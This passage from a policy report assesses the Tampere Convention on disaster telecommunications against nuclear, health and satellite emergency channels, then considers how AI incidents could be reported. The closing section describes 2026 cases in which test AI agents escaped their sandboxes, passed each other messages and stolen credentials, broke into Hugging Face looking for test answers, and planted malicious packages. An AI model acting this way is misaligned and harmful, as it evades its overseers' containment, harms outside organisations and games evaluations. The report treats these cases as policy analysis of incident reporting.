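| Japan, earthquake and tsunami, 2011 | Neither | No request recorded | 91 phones and 37 broadband terminals | About a week |
| Vanuatu, cyclone, 2015 | Neither | No request recorded | 40 phones and 10 broadband terminals | Within the month |

UN News' *Ugandan flood victims receive vital communication tools from UN agency* reported 25 terminals for Uganda's 2007 floods, while the Ugandan regulator counted 20 phones and two terminals. The dates for the 2010 mudslides come from ITU (2010). Satellite Today's *ITU Gears Up Satellite Initiatives* gives the dates of the 2010 announcements for Pakistan and Indonesia. It isn't clear whether Pakistan's 100 terminals include the equipment ITU sent in August.

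Parties to the treaty did not clearly get help sooner than other countries. Dominica and Uganda (in 2010) were among the quickest cases, but Uganda had waited for weeks in 2007. Nepal, which had not ratified the treaty, got equipment about as quickly as Uganda did in 2010. ITU also made some of its largest deployments in countries that had never signed, including Japan.

Pakistan is the most interesting case because ITU sent it equipment both before and after it joined the convention. After the 2005 earthquake, when Pakistan was not a party, ITU sent 55 terminals straight away. During the 2010 floods, a year and a half after Pakistan joined, ITU sent some equipment in August but didn't announce the 100 terminals until November. There is no visible improvement after joining, but the later date doesn't mean that joining slowed the response. An earthquake destroys a network in minutes, while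 the floods spread over weeks and kept some districts out of reach for months, so the need for equipment may have come later.

Even if membership saved two days at customs on average, the saving would be impossible to detect in these ten operations, because the wait ranged from less than a day to several weeks, mostly for reasons unrelated to the treaty. ITU's dates are also imprecise, since a phone it describes as "deployed" may be in use in the disaster area or still on its way from Geneva. And ITU publishes the log partly to publicise its own work, so the log is a poor source on shipments that went wrong.

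The comparison is also biased against finding a benefit, because every row involves a UN agency with import rights of its own. The Convention should matter most to charities and foreign governments' rescue teams that lack such rights. A better test would compare how long similar terminals, sent by similar charities, took to clear customs in a country that has joined the Convention and in a neighbouring country that has not. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

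The ten cases show that a country can get free satellite equipment within days without joining the Convention. ITU also lists later responses in three countries that were not parties, Haiti and Ecuador in 2016 and Mozambique in 2019, and another in Dominica in 2017. It gives no quantities or dispatch dates for these four responses, so they don't show how quickly equipment arrived.

All ten cases are also more than a decade old, so they cannot show how donors' cuts to humanitarian budgets in 2025 and 2026 have affected ITU's stock or the other organisations that provide emergency communications.

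### Nepal in 2015

The response to Nepal's earthquake of 25 April 2015 shows in more detail how help arrives without the treaty and where it is held up. Nepal had never ratified the Convention, so its customs officers had no duties under it.

Nepal's government made a general appeal for international humanitarian support on 26 April, without asking specifically for radios or satellite terminals. The UN activated the ETC the next day, together with the groups that coordinate other kinds of aid. For the most severe emergencies, activation brings in the ETC's global partners. The World Food Programme and Nepal's Ministry of Information and Communication already jointly led a local ETC group, so many of the people who needed to work together had met before.

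According to the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *ETC Situation Report #01* (2015), a team of six had been sent to Kathmandu by 28 April with two kits for sharing internet connections. Its members came from the World Food Programme, the equipment maker Ericsson's volunteer programme and Luxembourg's emergency.lu. The most useful preparation may have been the six satellite kits already in the country, four with the World Food Programme and two with UNICEF. They didn't have to clear customs or wait for a landing slot at Kathmandu's congested airport.

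In Nepal, the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster (ETC) was running shared internet services at five sites after ten days, GSMA's *Enabling critical connectivity in Nepal* reported. By mid-September it had 17 sites, and more than 1,550 relief workers from over 250 organisations had registered to use them, according to *ETC Situation Report #14* (2015). The ETC then planned to move users to local internet providers and hand its radio network to the UN's security department.

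Luxembourg had wanted to join the Convention mainly because of emergency.lu, but it was able to operate in Nepal and Vanuatu without the treaty's protection, since neither country was a party. For Nepal, emergency.lu sent one kit from Luxembourg and redirected two more from Vanuatu. A fourth had been working in western Nepal since 2013.

The ETC mainly serves relief workers. Télécoms Sans Frontières (TSF), the French charity that Glavany consulted, also works with people who have lost their own connections. TSF began in 1998, the year governments adopted the Convention, and satellite operators including Inmarsat and Eutelsat have supported it. GSMA's *Nepal Earthquake Response and Recovery Overview* (2015), a review by the mobile operators' trade association, explains how TSF chose where to work in Nepal. Mobile operators told TSF which areas had lost service, and TSF combined this with its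 own visits and interviews. Its teams then took satellite equipment to cut-off villages and let people make free calls. TSF leaves an area once commercial service returns.

The chairman of Nepal's regulator gave the heads of the mobile companies a direct line to him and granted temporary permissions over the phone, leaving the paperwork until later. The regulator also let the two largest operators use extra spectrum for a month to relieve congestion. Article 9 of the Convention suggests temporary waivers like these, though Nepal's regulator was not bound by it.

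Customs was a harder problem than licensing. Mobile operators had trouble importing replacement equipment, and the regulator could waive its own licensing rules but not import rules. Nearly five months after the earthquake, the ETC still listed customs regulations as a cause of delay and recommended storing more equipment in the country before disasters.

Getting a single item through customs could take a lot of effort. An association of Nepali computer professionals in the United States had donated an amateur radio repeater, which extends the range of handheld radios, to a university in Kathmandu. *Amateur Radio Repeater from US Clears Customs in Nepal* (2015), from ARRL, the American association for radio amateurs, describes how the donors sought help from the US State Department, the US embassy and Nepal's communications ministry. The minister personally contacted the radio amateur who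 was to receive the repeater, and customs released it the next day, 5 May. That week, ARRL still could not send equipment from its own stock because of transport and bureaucratic problems.

Ratification might have helped a little. If Nepal had been a party, the donors could have cited its duty to reduce import barriers, but customs could still have held the repeater if Nepali law required it. A published exemption for relief radios would have been more useful.

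The biggest problem for Nepal's mobile networks was electricity, which even perfect customs rules would not have fixed. Ncell, one of the two main operators, had about 220 of its roughly 2,600 cell sites out of service at first. A day later the number had passed 600, because the power grid had failed and backup supplies were running out. Some sites stayed down for days because engineers couldn't get a helicopter to reach them. The Convention does not give phone companies priority for diesel or helicopters.

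### Failure or quiet influence?

The Convention seems to have failed as a procedure for requesting help. Governments have had many chances to use it, but none is known to have done so. ITU, the ETC and TSF reach countries through their own agreements and contacts, whether or not those countries are parties to the Convention.

The treaty's supporters can argue that the Convention works as a model, and that its success should be judged by the national rules and standing arrangements that make formal requests unnecessary, rather than by the number of requests. ITU made a strong version of this claim in its 2007 newspaper supplement, calling the Convention "the global foundation" for using communications technology in relief work. OCHA pointed to the many countries that had set up emergency partnerships in advance. Ghaly, then chair of WGET, added that relief agencies could now rely on stand-by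 agreements, stockpiles and international lists of resources.

But Ghaly also said in the supplement that problems with importing and using equipment persisted in several countries that had ratified the Convention, some of them years earlier. He was helping to promote the treaty in an advertisement, so he had no reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. The stand-by agreements and stockpiles don't show that the Convention caused anything. ITU's agreements with Inmarsat and Thuraya, for example, are commercial partnerships that it could have negotiated without the treaty.

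The Convention may also have influenced later treaties. According to the unofficial 2007 commentary, commissioned by the organisers of a conference on emergency communications, people have seen the Convention since its adoption as an example for other agreements on humanitarian aid. It was the first treaty to define immunities for helpers who don't represent a state. The commentary doesn't name any agreement that followed the example.

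The best candidate for the Convention's influence on countries outside it is a disaster agreement that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted in 2005, seven years after the Convention. According to the IFRC, the agreement calls on member states to exempt relief equipment, including telecommunications equipment. No Southeast Asian country has joined the Convention, so the agreement may have spread one of the Convention's main ideas to governments that stayed outside. However, the idea was older than the Convention. In 1994, ITU's development conference had asked governments to remove regulatory barriers, and the Istanbul customs convention of 1990 already covered relief equipment. ASEAN's negotiators could have taken the idea from any of these sources or thought of it themselves.

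Nepal's telephone permissions raise the same difficulty. GSMA attributed them to global best-practice advice, although they look like Article 9 in practice. A week before the earthquake, GSMA had held a workshop in Nepal for more than 70 people from government, mobile companies and relief organisations, and it had discussed emergency rules with the regulator. GSMA has an interest in crediting its own workshop, but a meeting the week before is a more likely influence than a treaty Nepal had not ratified after sixteen years. The Convention may have shaped the advice, though nobody has shown this.

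There is also little sign that the general problem has gone away. A 2019 version of an ITU recommendation on moving radio equipment across borders still says relief workers are "often delayed" by import restrictions and lengthy customs procedures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ITU first issued the recommendation before 2006 and may have kept some of the old wording.

The most plausible way the Convention could have quietly influenced disaster response is through ITU's advice to governments. ITU considers its most important role in disasters to be ensuring that countries have suitable laws and policies. It also wants to tell governments what equipment is coming and help relief organisations with customs clearance and licences. These are the Convention's aims, and the treaty gives ITU an agreed text to work from. But ITU offers similar help to countries that haven't joined.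 In 2011 it sent satellite terminals to Cabo Verde because of a volcano and helped the government plan its emergency communications, seven years before the country joined the Convention. If the two are connected, ITU's help may have led Cabo Verde to join.

The claim that the convention has had a quiet influence is plausible but mostly unproven. It would be much stronger if a government had written a licence or customs exemption to carry out Article 9 and a relief team had then used it to bring in equipment, but no such case has come to light.

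## How other international emergency channels have fared

Governments in trouble may call the people they already know, whatever treaties they have signed, which would explain the Convention's lack of recorded use. If so, other emergency treaties should be just as neglected, and informal arrangements should be used more. Four other channels offer a rough test. Two are nuclear treaties from 1986, one on warning other countries of an accident and the other on helping after one. The third is the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. The fourth is the International Charter "Space and Major Disasters", under which space agencies voluntarily supply satellite images after disasters.

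Contact points in these channels exchange messages all year, but most of the messages are not formal acts under any treaty. A treaty can therefore appear to be used often even when governments have rarely invoked it.

### The nuclear conventions

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident publicly only two days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected radiation. Five months after the accident, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted both nuclear conventions in one special session. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. It had that consent on the day it opened for signature and was in force a month later. The Tampere Convention needed the consent of thirty states and took six and a half years to enter into force.

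The Early Notification Convention has a definite trigger: an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must then notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith". Each party must also name a contact point that is available at all times. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, of which 132 are states and four are international organisations. *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, records accessions by Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan in 2025.

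The Assistance Convention is the treaty most like the Tampere Convention. A State Party that needs help may ask any other party, directly or through the IAEA, and must specify the scope and type of help. A party that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help, and may refuse. Article 4 of the Tampere Convention repeats these rules almost unchanged.

The two treaties differ on immunity for foreign helpers. The Assistance Convention makes no general exception for national law, but a government may opt out of the main immunity paragraphs by declaration when it joins. The 1996 draft of the Tampere Convention took the same approach, but the negotiators later dropped it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counted 128 parties to the Assistance Convention, including the same four organisations. So firm immunities with an opt-out did not deter governments from joining, at least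 so soon after Chernobyl.

#### Who answers the telephone

The IAEA has run an Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna since 2005. According to the IAEA's *EPR Insights*, the centre had operated continuously for more than 130,000 hours by its fifteenth year, with some staff on duty and others on call. It has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 people on standby, according to an IAEA article reprinted in Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*.

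The network covers more countries than either treaty. Energy Jobline (2026), reprinting the same article, reports more than 1,500 users from 173 member states and 21 international organisations. The figure of 173 states is about 40 more than the Early Notification Convention binds.

The IAEA also holds emergency exercises, and its *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) lists 13 under the two conventions between July 2024 and June 2025. The largest lasted 36 hours and simulated a severe emergency at Romania's Cernavodă power plant. Romania made a mock request for assistance, and field teams from eight countries, including Canada, Israel and the United States, practised measuring radiation in response. There is no known exercise in which one country asked another for satellite terminals under the Tampere Convention and tried to get them through customs.

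#### Everyday traffic and formal use

The IAEA's annual report for 2019 gives yearly counts of the agency's emergency work since 2005. The counts total 3,065 recorded events over 15 years. The agency's emergency centre responded to 486 of them, made 124 offers of help (which the IAEA calls "good offices") and sent 22 assistance missions.

Very little of this was formal use. The 3,065 events include some the centre learned about from earthquake alerts or the news, and few can have involved radiation that might cross a border. The 22 missions are the closest measure of the Assistance Convention's use, but the IAEA can send a mission without a government formally invoking the treaty. Even if every mission counted as a use of the treaty, that would be about three every two years.

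The figures for 2011 are a good reason not to judge a channel by its traffic. The worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl happened at Fukushima that March, yet 2011 had the fewest recorded events (105) and responses (nine) of any year in the period.

The centre learned of the Japanese earthquake from a seismic alert. Later that day, Japanese authorities told it that the Fukushima Daiichi plant had lost its outside power supply, and they kept sending reports as the accident developed. The notification network worked, although governments and the public complained that information came out slowly. Japan does not appear to have made a formal request under the Assistance Convention, but the IAEA sent monitoring teams, and the United States and others helped directly. As a rich country with close allies, Japan had little need of the treaty's procedure, even though the treaty was written for this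 kind of accident.

Ukraine has relied on the nuclear channel much more. On 24 February 2022, the day of Russia's full-scale invasion, its nuclear regulator contacted the centre as the country's competent authority under the Early Notification Convention. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023), the regulator reported that the government had imposed martial law and that there was an alert at Chernobyl. No release had triggered the duty to notify, so the treaty did not require this message, but Ukraine used the treaty's contact network to send it.

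In late April 2022, Ukraine sent the IAEA a long list of equipment it needed, including radiation monitors, protective material and diesel generators. The IAEA reported that summer that eleven states had soon offered some of it. All eleven belonged to the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), in which governments register the experts and equipment they could send abroad. The IAEA built RANET to put the Assistance Convention into practice, so Ukraine's request went through a system created to implement the treaty, whether or not the request cited it. The inventory of telecommunications equipment under Article 8 of the Tampere Convention might have become something like RANET.

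Most of the network's traffic is still about the war in Ukraine. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA's secure website carried more than 220 posts about Ukraine, while member states used it to report 35 events of all kinds.

A contact network works only if both sides respond. On 2 March 2026, after military strikes on Iran, the IAEA (2026) told its board that its emergency centre was trying to reach Iran's nuclear regulator but had received no reply. The agency had to rely on radiation monitors in neighbouring countries, which showed no increase.

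### The International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the International Health Regulations, whose current version dates from 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic. The Regulations are legally binding, and they bind every WHO member automatically unless it opts out by a deadline. They therefore have 196 States Parties without 196 separate ratifications, though the count has been less certain since the United States left WHO in January 2026. If the Tampere Convention had worked this way, the 31 governments that signed it but took no further action would be parties.

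The Regulations tell health officials when to raise the alarm, using four questions about an outbreak or other event:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require notification every time. Every country must have a national focal point that WHO can reach at any hour, and WHO keeps its own contact points on duty for the focal points to reach.

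WHO can start an inquiry before the affected government reports anything. It may act on news reports or other unofficial sources and ask the government to verify them, and the government then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. On 31 December 2019, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO staff picked up a public statement from Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked China for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

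WHO deals with hundreds of health events a year. Many never become formal notifications, because a focal point can consult WHO informally about an event that falls short of the threshold, and WHO finds other events itself. Most of the work happens well below the top level, a "public health emergency of international concern", which only WHO's Director-General can declare. There were eight such declarations from 2009 to 2024, for influenza, polio, Zika, COVID-19, Ebola (twice) and mpox (twice).

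### The Space and Major Disasters Charter

The space charter is the closest thing to a test of how an emergency channel works without a treaty. After a UN space conference in July 1999, a year after governments adopted the Tampere Convention, the European, French and Canadian space agencies agreed to share satellite images for disaster relief. The charter started work in November 2000. It now has 17 members, all space agencies or satellite operators, which contribute "on a best-effort basis" and charge users nothing.

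An authorised user, usually a national disaster agency, contacts a single access point that is open day and night. The members then point their satellites at the disaster area, and specialists turn the images into maps, for example of flooded districts or collapsed buildings. The Canadian Space Agency's *A Global Response to Disasters* (2025) counts 98 authorised users from 87 countries. At first only users in member states could make requests. The charter later let disaster agencies anywhere apply for access, and 43 countries had gained it this way by the end of 2024.

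The International Charter: Space and Major Disasters has been used often. Its *1,000 activations for the International Charter* (2025) dates the thousandth activation to 3 November 2025, by which time the charter had covered disasters in 146 countries. Its *24th Annual Report of the Charter* counts 85 activations in 52 countries during 2024, the most in any year so far. Activating the charter is a formal act, so these figures measure real use much better than the IAEA's count of events does.

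Authorised users in the country where the disaster happened made 45% of the requests that activated the International Charter: Space and Major Disasters. The rest came from users in other countries, the UN or Sentinel Asia, a regional satellite initiative. UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, requested 22 of the 85 activations in 2024, according to the Charter's *Global Reach*. It also requested the thousandth activation, the day after an earthquake near Mazar-e Sharif in Afghanistan. Under Article 4 of the Tampere Convention, only the affected government could have requested assistance.

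An activation does not prove that the images helped anyone. The maps from Mazar-e Sharif showed little visible damage, which the charter's members reasonably count as useful information, but a total of a thousand activations does not show how many rescues succeeded.

### Comparing the channels

| Channel | What starts it | Who may start it | Who is on duty day and night | Coverage | Recorded use |
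|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampere Convention (treaty, 1998) | A need for telecommunications help in a disaster | The affected government | Nobody under the treaty; OCHA has its own duty system | 50 states | No known formal request |
| Early Notification Convention (treaty, 1986) | An accident whose radiation may cross a border | The state where it happens must; others may report lesser events | IAEA centre and national contact points | 132 states | Formal notifications rare; 35 events of all kinds reported by states in the year to June 2025 |
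| Assistance Convention (treaty, 1986) | A need for help in a nuclear or radiological emergency | The state that needs help | The same IAEA centre | 124 states in 2020 | 22 missions from 2005 to 2019, not all necessarily formal requests |
| International Health Regulations (binding, 2005) | Two "yes" answers to four questions | The affected state must; WHO can start from other reports | WHO contact points and national focal points | 196 states | Hundreds of events a year; eight declared emergencies from 2009 to 2024 |
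| Space and Major Disasters Charter (voluntary, 2000) | A request for images after a disaster | Authorised users, including some outside the affected country | A single access point | Users in 87 countries | 1,000 activations by November 2025; 85 in 2024 |

The Convention's treaty status does not explain its record. The nuclear conventions and the Health Regulations are also binding, and governments use the networks built around them every week. The charter has also done well, though it is not a treaty.

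The kind of message matters more. A warning takes little effort to send and commits nobody to anything further, so notification channels understandably carry most of the traffic. Requests for people and equipment are much rarer, even in the nuclear field, which has a staffed centre, a register of equipment and regular practice. The Assistance Convention is therefore the fairest comparison for Tampere, and it leads to only one or two missions in a typical year. Tampere's total of zero looks less like a special failure in that light, though it is still lower than the Assistance Convention's 22.

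All four of the busier channels have staff on duty around the clock who know what to do next. OCHA also has duty officers, but as of 2022 they had no Tampere procedure to follow. In two of the channels, an outsider can also start the process. This probably explains much of the charter's use, since more than half of its activations came from outside the affected country.

Five cases are too few to separate one cause from another, so they don't establish that a night desk would have saved the Convention. A channel may attract staff because it is already busy, and several other explanations also fit.

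The frequency of emergencies is the easiest of these to check, because the charter and the Convention cover many of the same floods, storms and earthquakes. At its average rate of 46 activations a year, the charter had about 830 from 2007 to 2024. Tampere's parties are about a quarter of the world's countries, so their share might be 200. If only one in ten of those disasters seriously damaged telephone networks, there would still have been 20 occasions for a request. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and Tampere's many European members may have fewer disasters than average, but a shortage of disasters can't plausibly explain the total of zero requests.

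Money is much harder to rule out as an explanation. The IAEA and WHO pay for their emergency staff, and the charter's members together own more than 270 satellites, while the Tampere Convention came with no budget. A staffed desk may just be a result of good funding, in which case the funding is the real cause.

Political shocks explain why states join these channels better than they explain how much the channels are used. Chernobyl led to two treaties in five months, and SARS helped get the Health Regulations revised after years of slow negotiation. The Tampere Convention had no such shock, since the Indian Ocean tsunami came too late. But the space charter is the busiest formal channel of the five even though no single disaster launched it, so a channel can be heavily used without one.

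Two further differences have nothing to do with the channels' design. First, satellite terminals have to pass through customs, the obstacle the Convention was supposed to remove. The charter avoids it by supplying satellite images, and health warnings avoid it too. Second, a government that has lost its telephone network can get free equipment from ITU without a treaty, but a country that wants to warn all its neighbours about radiation at once has no comparable alternative to the IAEA.

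### The planned UN treaty on disasters

Governments are preparing to negotiate a much broader disaster treaty. In December 2024, the General Assembly decided to conclude, by the end of 2027, a binding agreement on the protection of persons in the event of disasters. Negotiations will start from 18 draft articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2016.

A working group met in April 2026 to combine the draft articles and governments' proposals into one text. A preparatory committee was scheduled to meet from 31 August to 4 September. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* lists three meetings on the subject on 13 and 14 October. The main conference is due to run from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if delegates need them. It was planned for Manila, but the United Nations has announced that it will be held elsewhere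 and did not at first name the new location.

Several governments that never joined the Tampere Convention have sent in proposals. The United Nations list includes China, Japan, Mexico, Indonesia, Germany and Nepal. The United States sent its submission after the preparatory committee. Sending a proposal doesn't commit a government to joining, and some proposals may be attempts to weaken the text.

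The draft articles draw lightly on the Tampere Convention. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2023) cites the Convention as one precedent for describing the kind of response a disaster needs. The commission also considered borrowing the Convention's definition of a disaster, under which the disaster is the disruption of society rather than the earthquake or flood that caused it. It chose to define a disaster as a "calamitous event" because it wanted a more precise legal definition, but it kept serious disruption of society as part of that definition. Telecommunications equipment appears in the draft only in a list of relief goods.

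The draft goes further than Tampere on requests for help. A government whose disaster clearly exceeds its own capacity would have a duty to seek help, and could not "arbitrarily" refuse consent to it. Under Tampere, a government may choose not to ask for help, or may refuse it, without giving a reason. A state that received a request would still only have to consider it quickly and reply.

The draft's provisions on customs and immunities have the same weakness as Articles 5 and 9. The affected state must take the measures needed to let helpers and equipment in, but only "within its national law". The draft usefully adds that the state must make sure relief teams can easily find the laws that apply to them. If governments complied, a team could look up a country's radio and customs rules without waiting for the list that the Tampere coordinator was supposed to circulate.

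The 2016 draft names no coordinator and does not require contact points or round-the-clock service. Delegates could still add these in 2027, or leave that work to OCHA and other bodies that already do some of it.

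## What the record suggests for AI incidents

The planned UN disaster treaty will probably not take effect for several years. A government that suffers a serious AI incident before then will have to rely on existing agreements such as the Tampere Convention, whose definition of a disaster is broad enough to cover some AI incidents.

### Could the Convention already apply?

Suppose a company in Belmark, one of the invented countries, is testing an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into Avaria's main mobile operator and corrupts the database used to identify customers' phones. Calls fail across Avaria, including calls for ambulances.

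This looks like a disaster under Article 1, because the disruption is serious and the threat to life is widespread. Avaria could argue that "human activity" caused it, because people built and ran the agent. Belmark might reply that nobody told the agent to attack a phone company, but then the collapse would be an accident, which the definition also covers. The scale requirement is harder to meet than the cause requirement. For example, an agent that steals passwords from one company doesn't seriously disrupt the functioning of society.

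Avaria could then ask Belmark for satellite terminals, as it did in the flood. It could also ask for engineers to rebuild the database, because the treaty text on Overheid.nl counts personnel, information and network capacity as telecommunication resources. Avaria might also request the agent's activity logs, arguing that its engineers need them to restore phone service. That argument is reasonable, but Belmark could still refuse, because Article 4 requires only a prompt answer.

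The Convention also lets Avaria approach a satellite company directly. This provision probably doesn't cover the AI developer, which is neither a relief organisation nor a supplier of telecommunications for relief work. Avaria can still telephone the developer without relying on the Convention.

When donors set a price, they must consider eight factors, one of which is "the place of origin of the disaster". Belmark would therefore have to consider that the agent came from its own territory, and in practice it might charge less for airtime as a result. The treaty goes no further than this toward making the source of an AI disaster pay for it.

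The Convention is much less useful before the phones fail. Suppose the developer noticed the escape on Monday and told Belmark's government on Tuesday, and Avaria's network collapsed on Friday. Belmark could have kept quiet all week without clearly breaching the treaty, because Article 3 only suggests sharing information about natural hazards, health hazards and disasters. An escaped agent is not a natural hazard, but it might be a health hazard, since that definition covers more than disease. It includes any "other event posing a significant threat to human life or health" that could trigger a disaster.

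The parties could amend the Convention to add a duty to warn, but the procedure is slow. The duty would still not bind the United States, which has only signed the Convention, or China, which is not on the list on Overheid.nl.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. The known cases are good evidence of who knows what in the first days of an incident, though none came near the Convention's definition of a disaster.

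The most serious incident began at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to isolate the test machines from the internet, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online through flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages. They also used the server to leave each other notes and share stolen credentials. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test, and ran code on dozens of its servers.

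In late May, during earlier training runs, one OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The agents' activity knocked out the package server on 4 July, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI rebuilt the server, and the agents were back online the day it finished.

By 11 July the agents were running code at Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were and described the model as "still not known" (quoted in Willison 2026). OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack (OpenAI 2026). A week later it added that the agents had also got into four accounts on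 four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. The company notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing.

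In one of these incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials it stole from the scanner to get further into the company's systems.

A government can also be the source of an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It reported the incident on 4 August, the same day OpenAI disclosed more escapes. According to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026), the two disclosures included an agent that faked identities to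 plant malware and one that broke into a real website.

### What a warning would have to contain

| What others need to know | What happened in 2026 | Who knew first |
|---|---|---|
| That an attack is under way | Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July | The victim |
| Whose agent is responsible | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | The developer |
| How the agent gets in | OpenAI's agents used unknown flaws in the package server and at Hugging Face | The developer and the victim each knew part |
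| Who else may be affected | Agents used accounts on four other services; 15 systems ran the PyPI package | Mostly the developer |
| Whether the agent is still running | OpenAI began stopping its test runs on 19 July | The developer |

A first warning about an AI agent will almost certainly be incomplete, so a channel for such warnings would need to carry corrections as well as alerts. OpenAI, for example, was still finding more affected accounts a week after its announcement. A Tampere request, by contrast, can be complete when a government sends it, because the government knows roughly how many terminals it wants.

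Some of the information is also dangerous to share. A description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers, including foreign intelligence services, as much as it helps defenders. One answer is to send the warning widely but give the technical details only to the software's maker until a fix is ready. OpenAI reported the flaws in its package server to the vendor, which is normal practice in computer security.

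### What the law requires now

Existing reporting laws mainly direct companies to a regulator, and don't give that regulator a route to foreign governments.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, sets deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

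*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The agents were taking part in tests, and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays the Bloomberg story. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

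The Commission had sent both companies requests for information by mid-October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Commission asked, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. More than two months after the disclosures, a regulator that can impose large fines was still asking for information that a good warning would have included in the first week.

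California passed its own law, SB 53, in 2025. As signed, it requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Much of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on physical harm, so it may not have covered an intrusion that injured nobody.

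The United Nations has no obvious office for handling AI emergencies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI to assess evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others can exchange views. The dialogue is planned to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution did not give either body the task of receiving incident reports.

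### The channels on offer

The most concrete plan for a channel between governments comes from the United States and China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported on 21 September that the two countries had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced they would establish a channel.

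The Chinese and American announcements use slightly different terms. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers to a channel for "AI incidents", while the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) refers to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both, explains that this is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But many people use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, and an official who didn't want to report an embarrassing incident could use the difference as an excuse.

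Neither announcement specifies what would trigger a message, who would answer it or how fast. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. So far the channel is even less detailed than Article 4 of the Convention, although it covers warnings, which Article 4 doesn't.

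Other people want something broader, and they disagree about how formal it should be:

- **A binding treaty.** The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists, former politicians and others launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. It is mainly about forbidding dangerous uses and behaviour. A treaty that only required governments to report incidents would ask less of them, and might be easier to negotiate.
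- **A network without binding duties.** Nine countries and the EU founded a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024 to cooperate on testing and research. Its members have technical staff who could understand a warning. China was not a founder, and the British incident is a reminder that an institute may sometimes have to report on itself.
- **A job for an existing UN body.** Governments could attach an incident desk to the new dialogue, to the ITU or to OCHA. This would save them from creating an organisation, but they did the same thing with the Tampere Convention, and OCHA received the duties without the money.

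*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is closest to the second position. It argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Anthropic went beyond a warning system in its August post, calling for a verifiable mechanism through which the industry could coordinate the pace of AI development, with government involved. Such a mechanism would need some regular reporting, but its purpose would be to slow companies down when necessary, not to alert the victims of an attack.

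### Contact points before legal text

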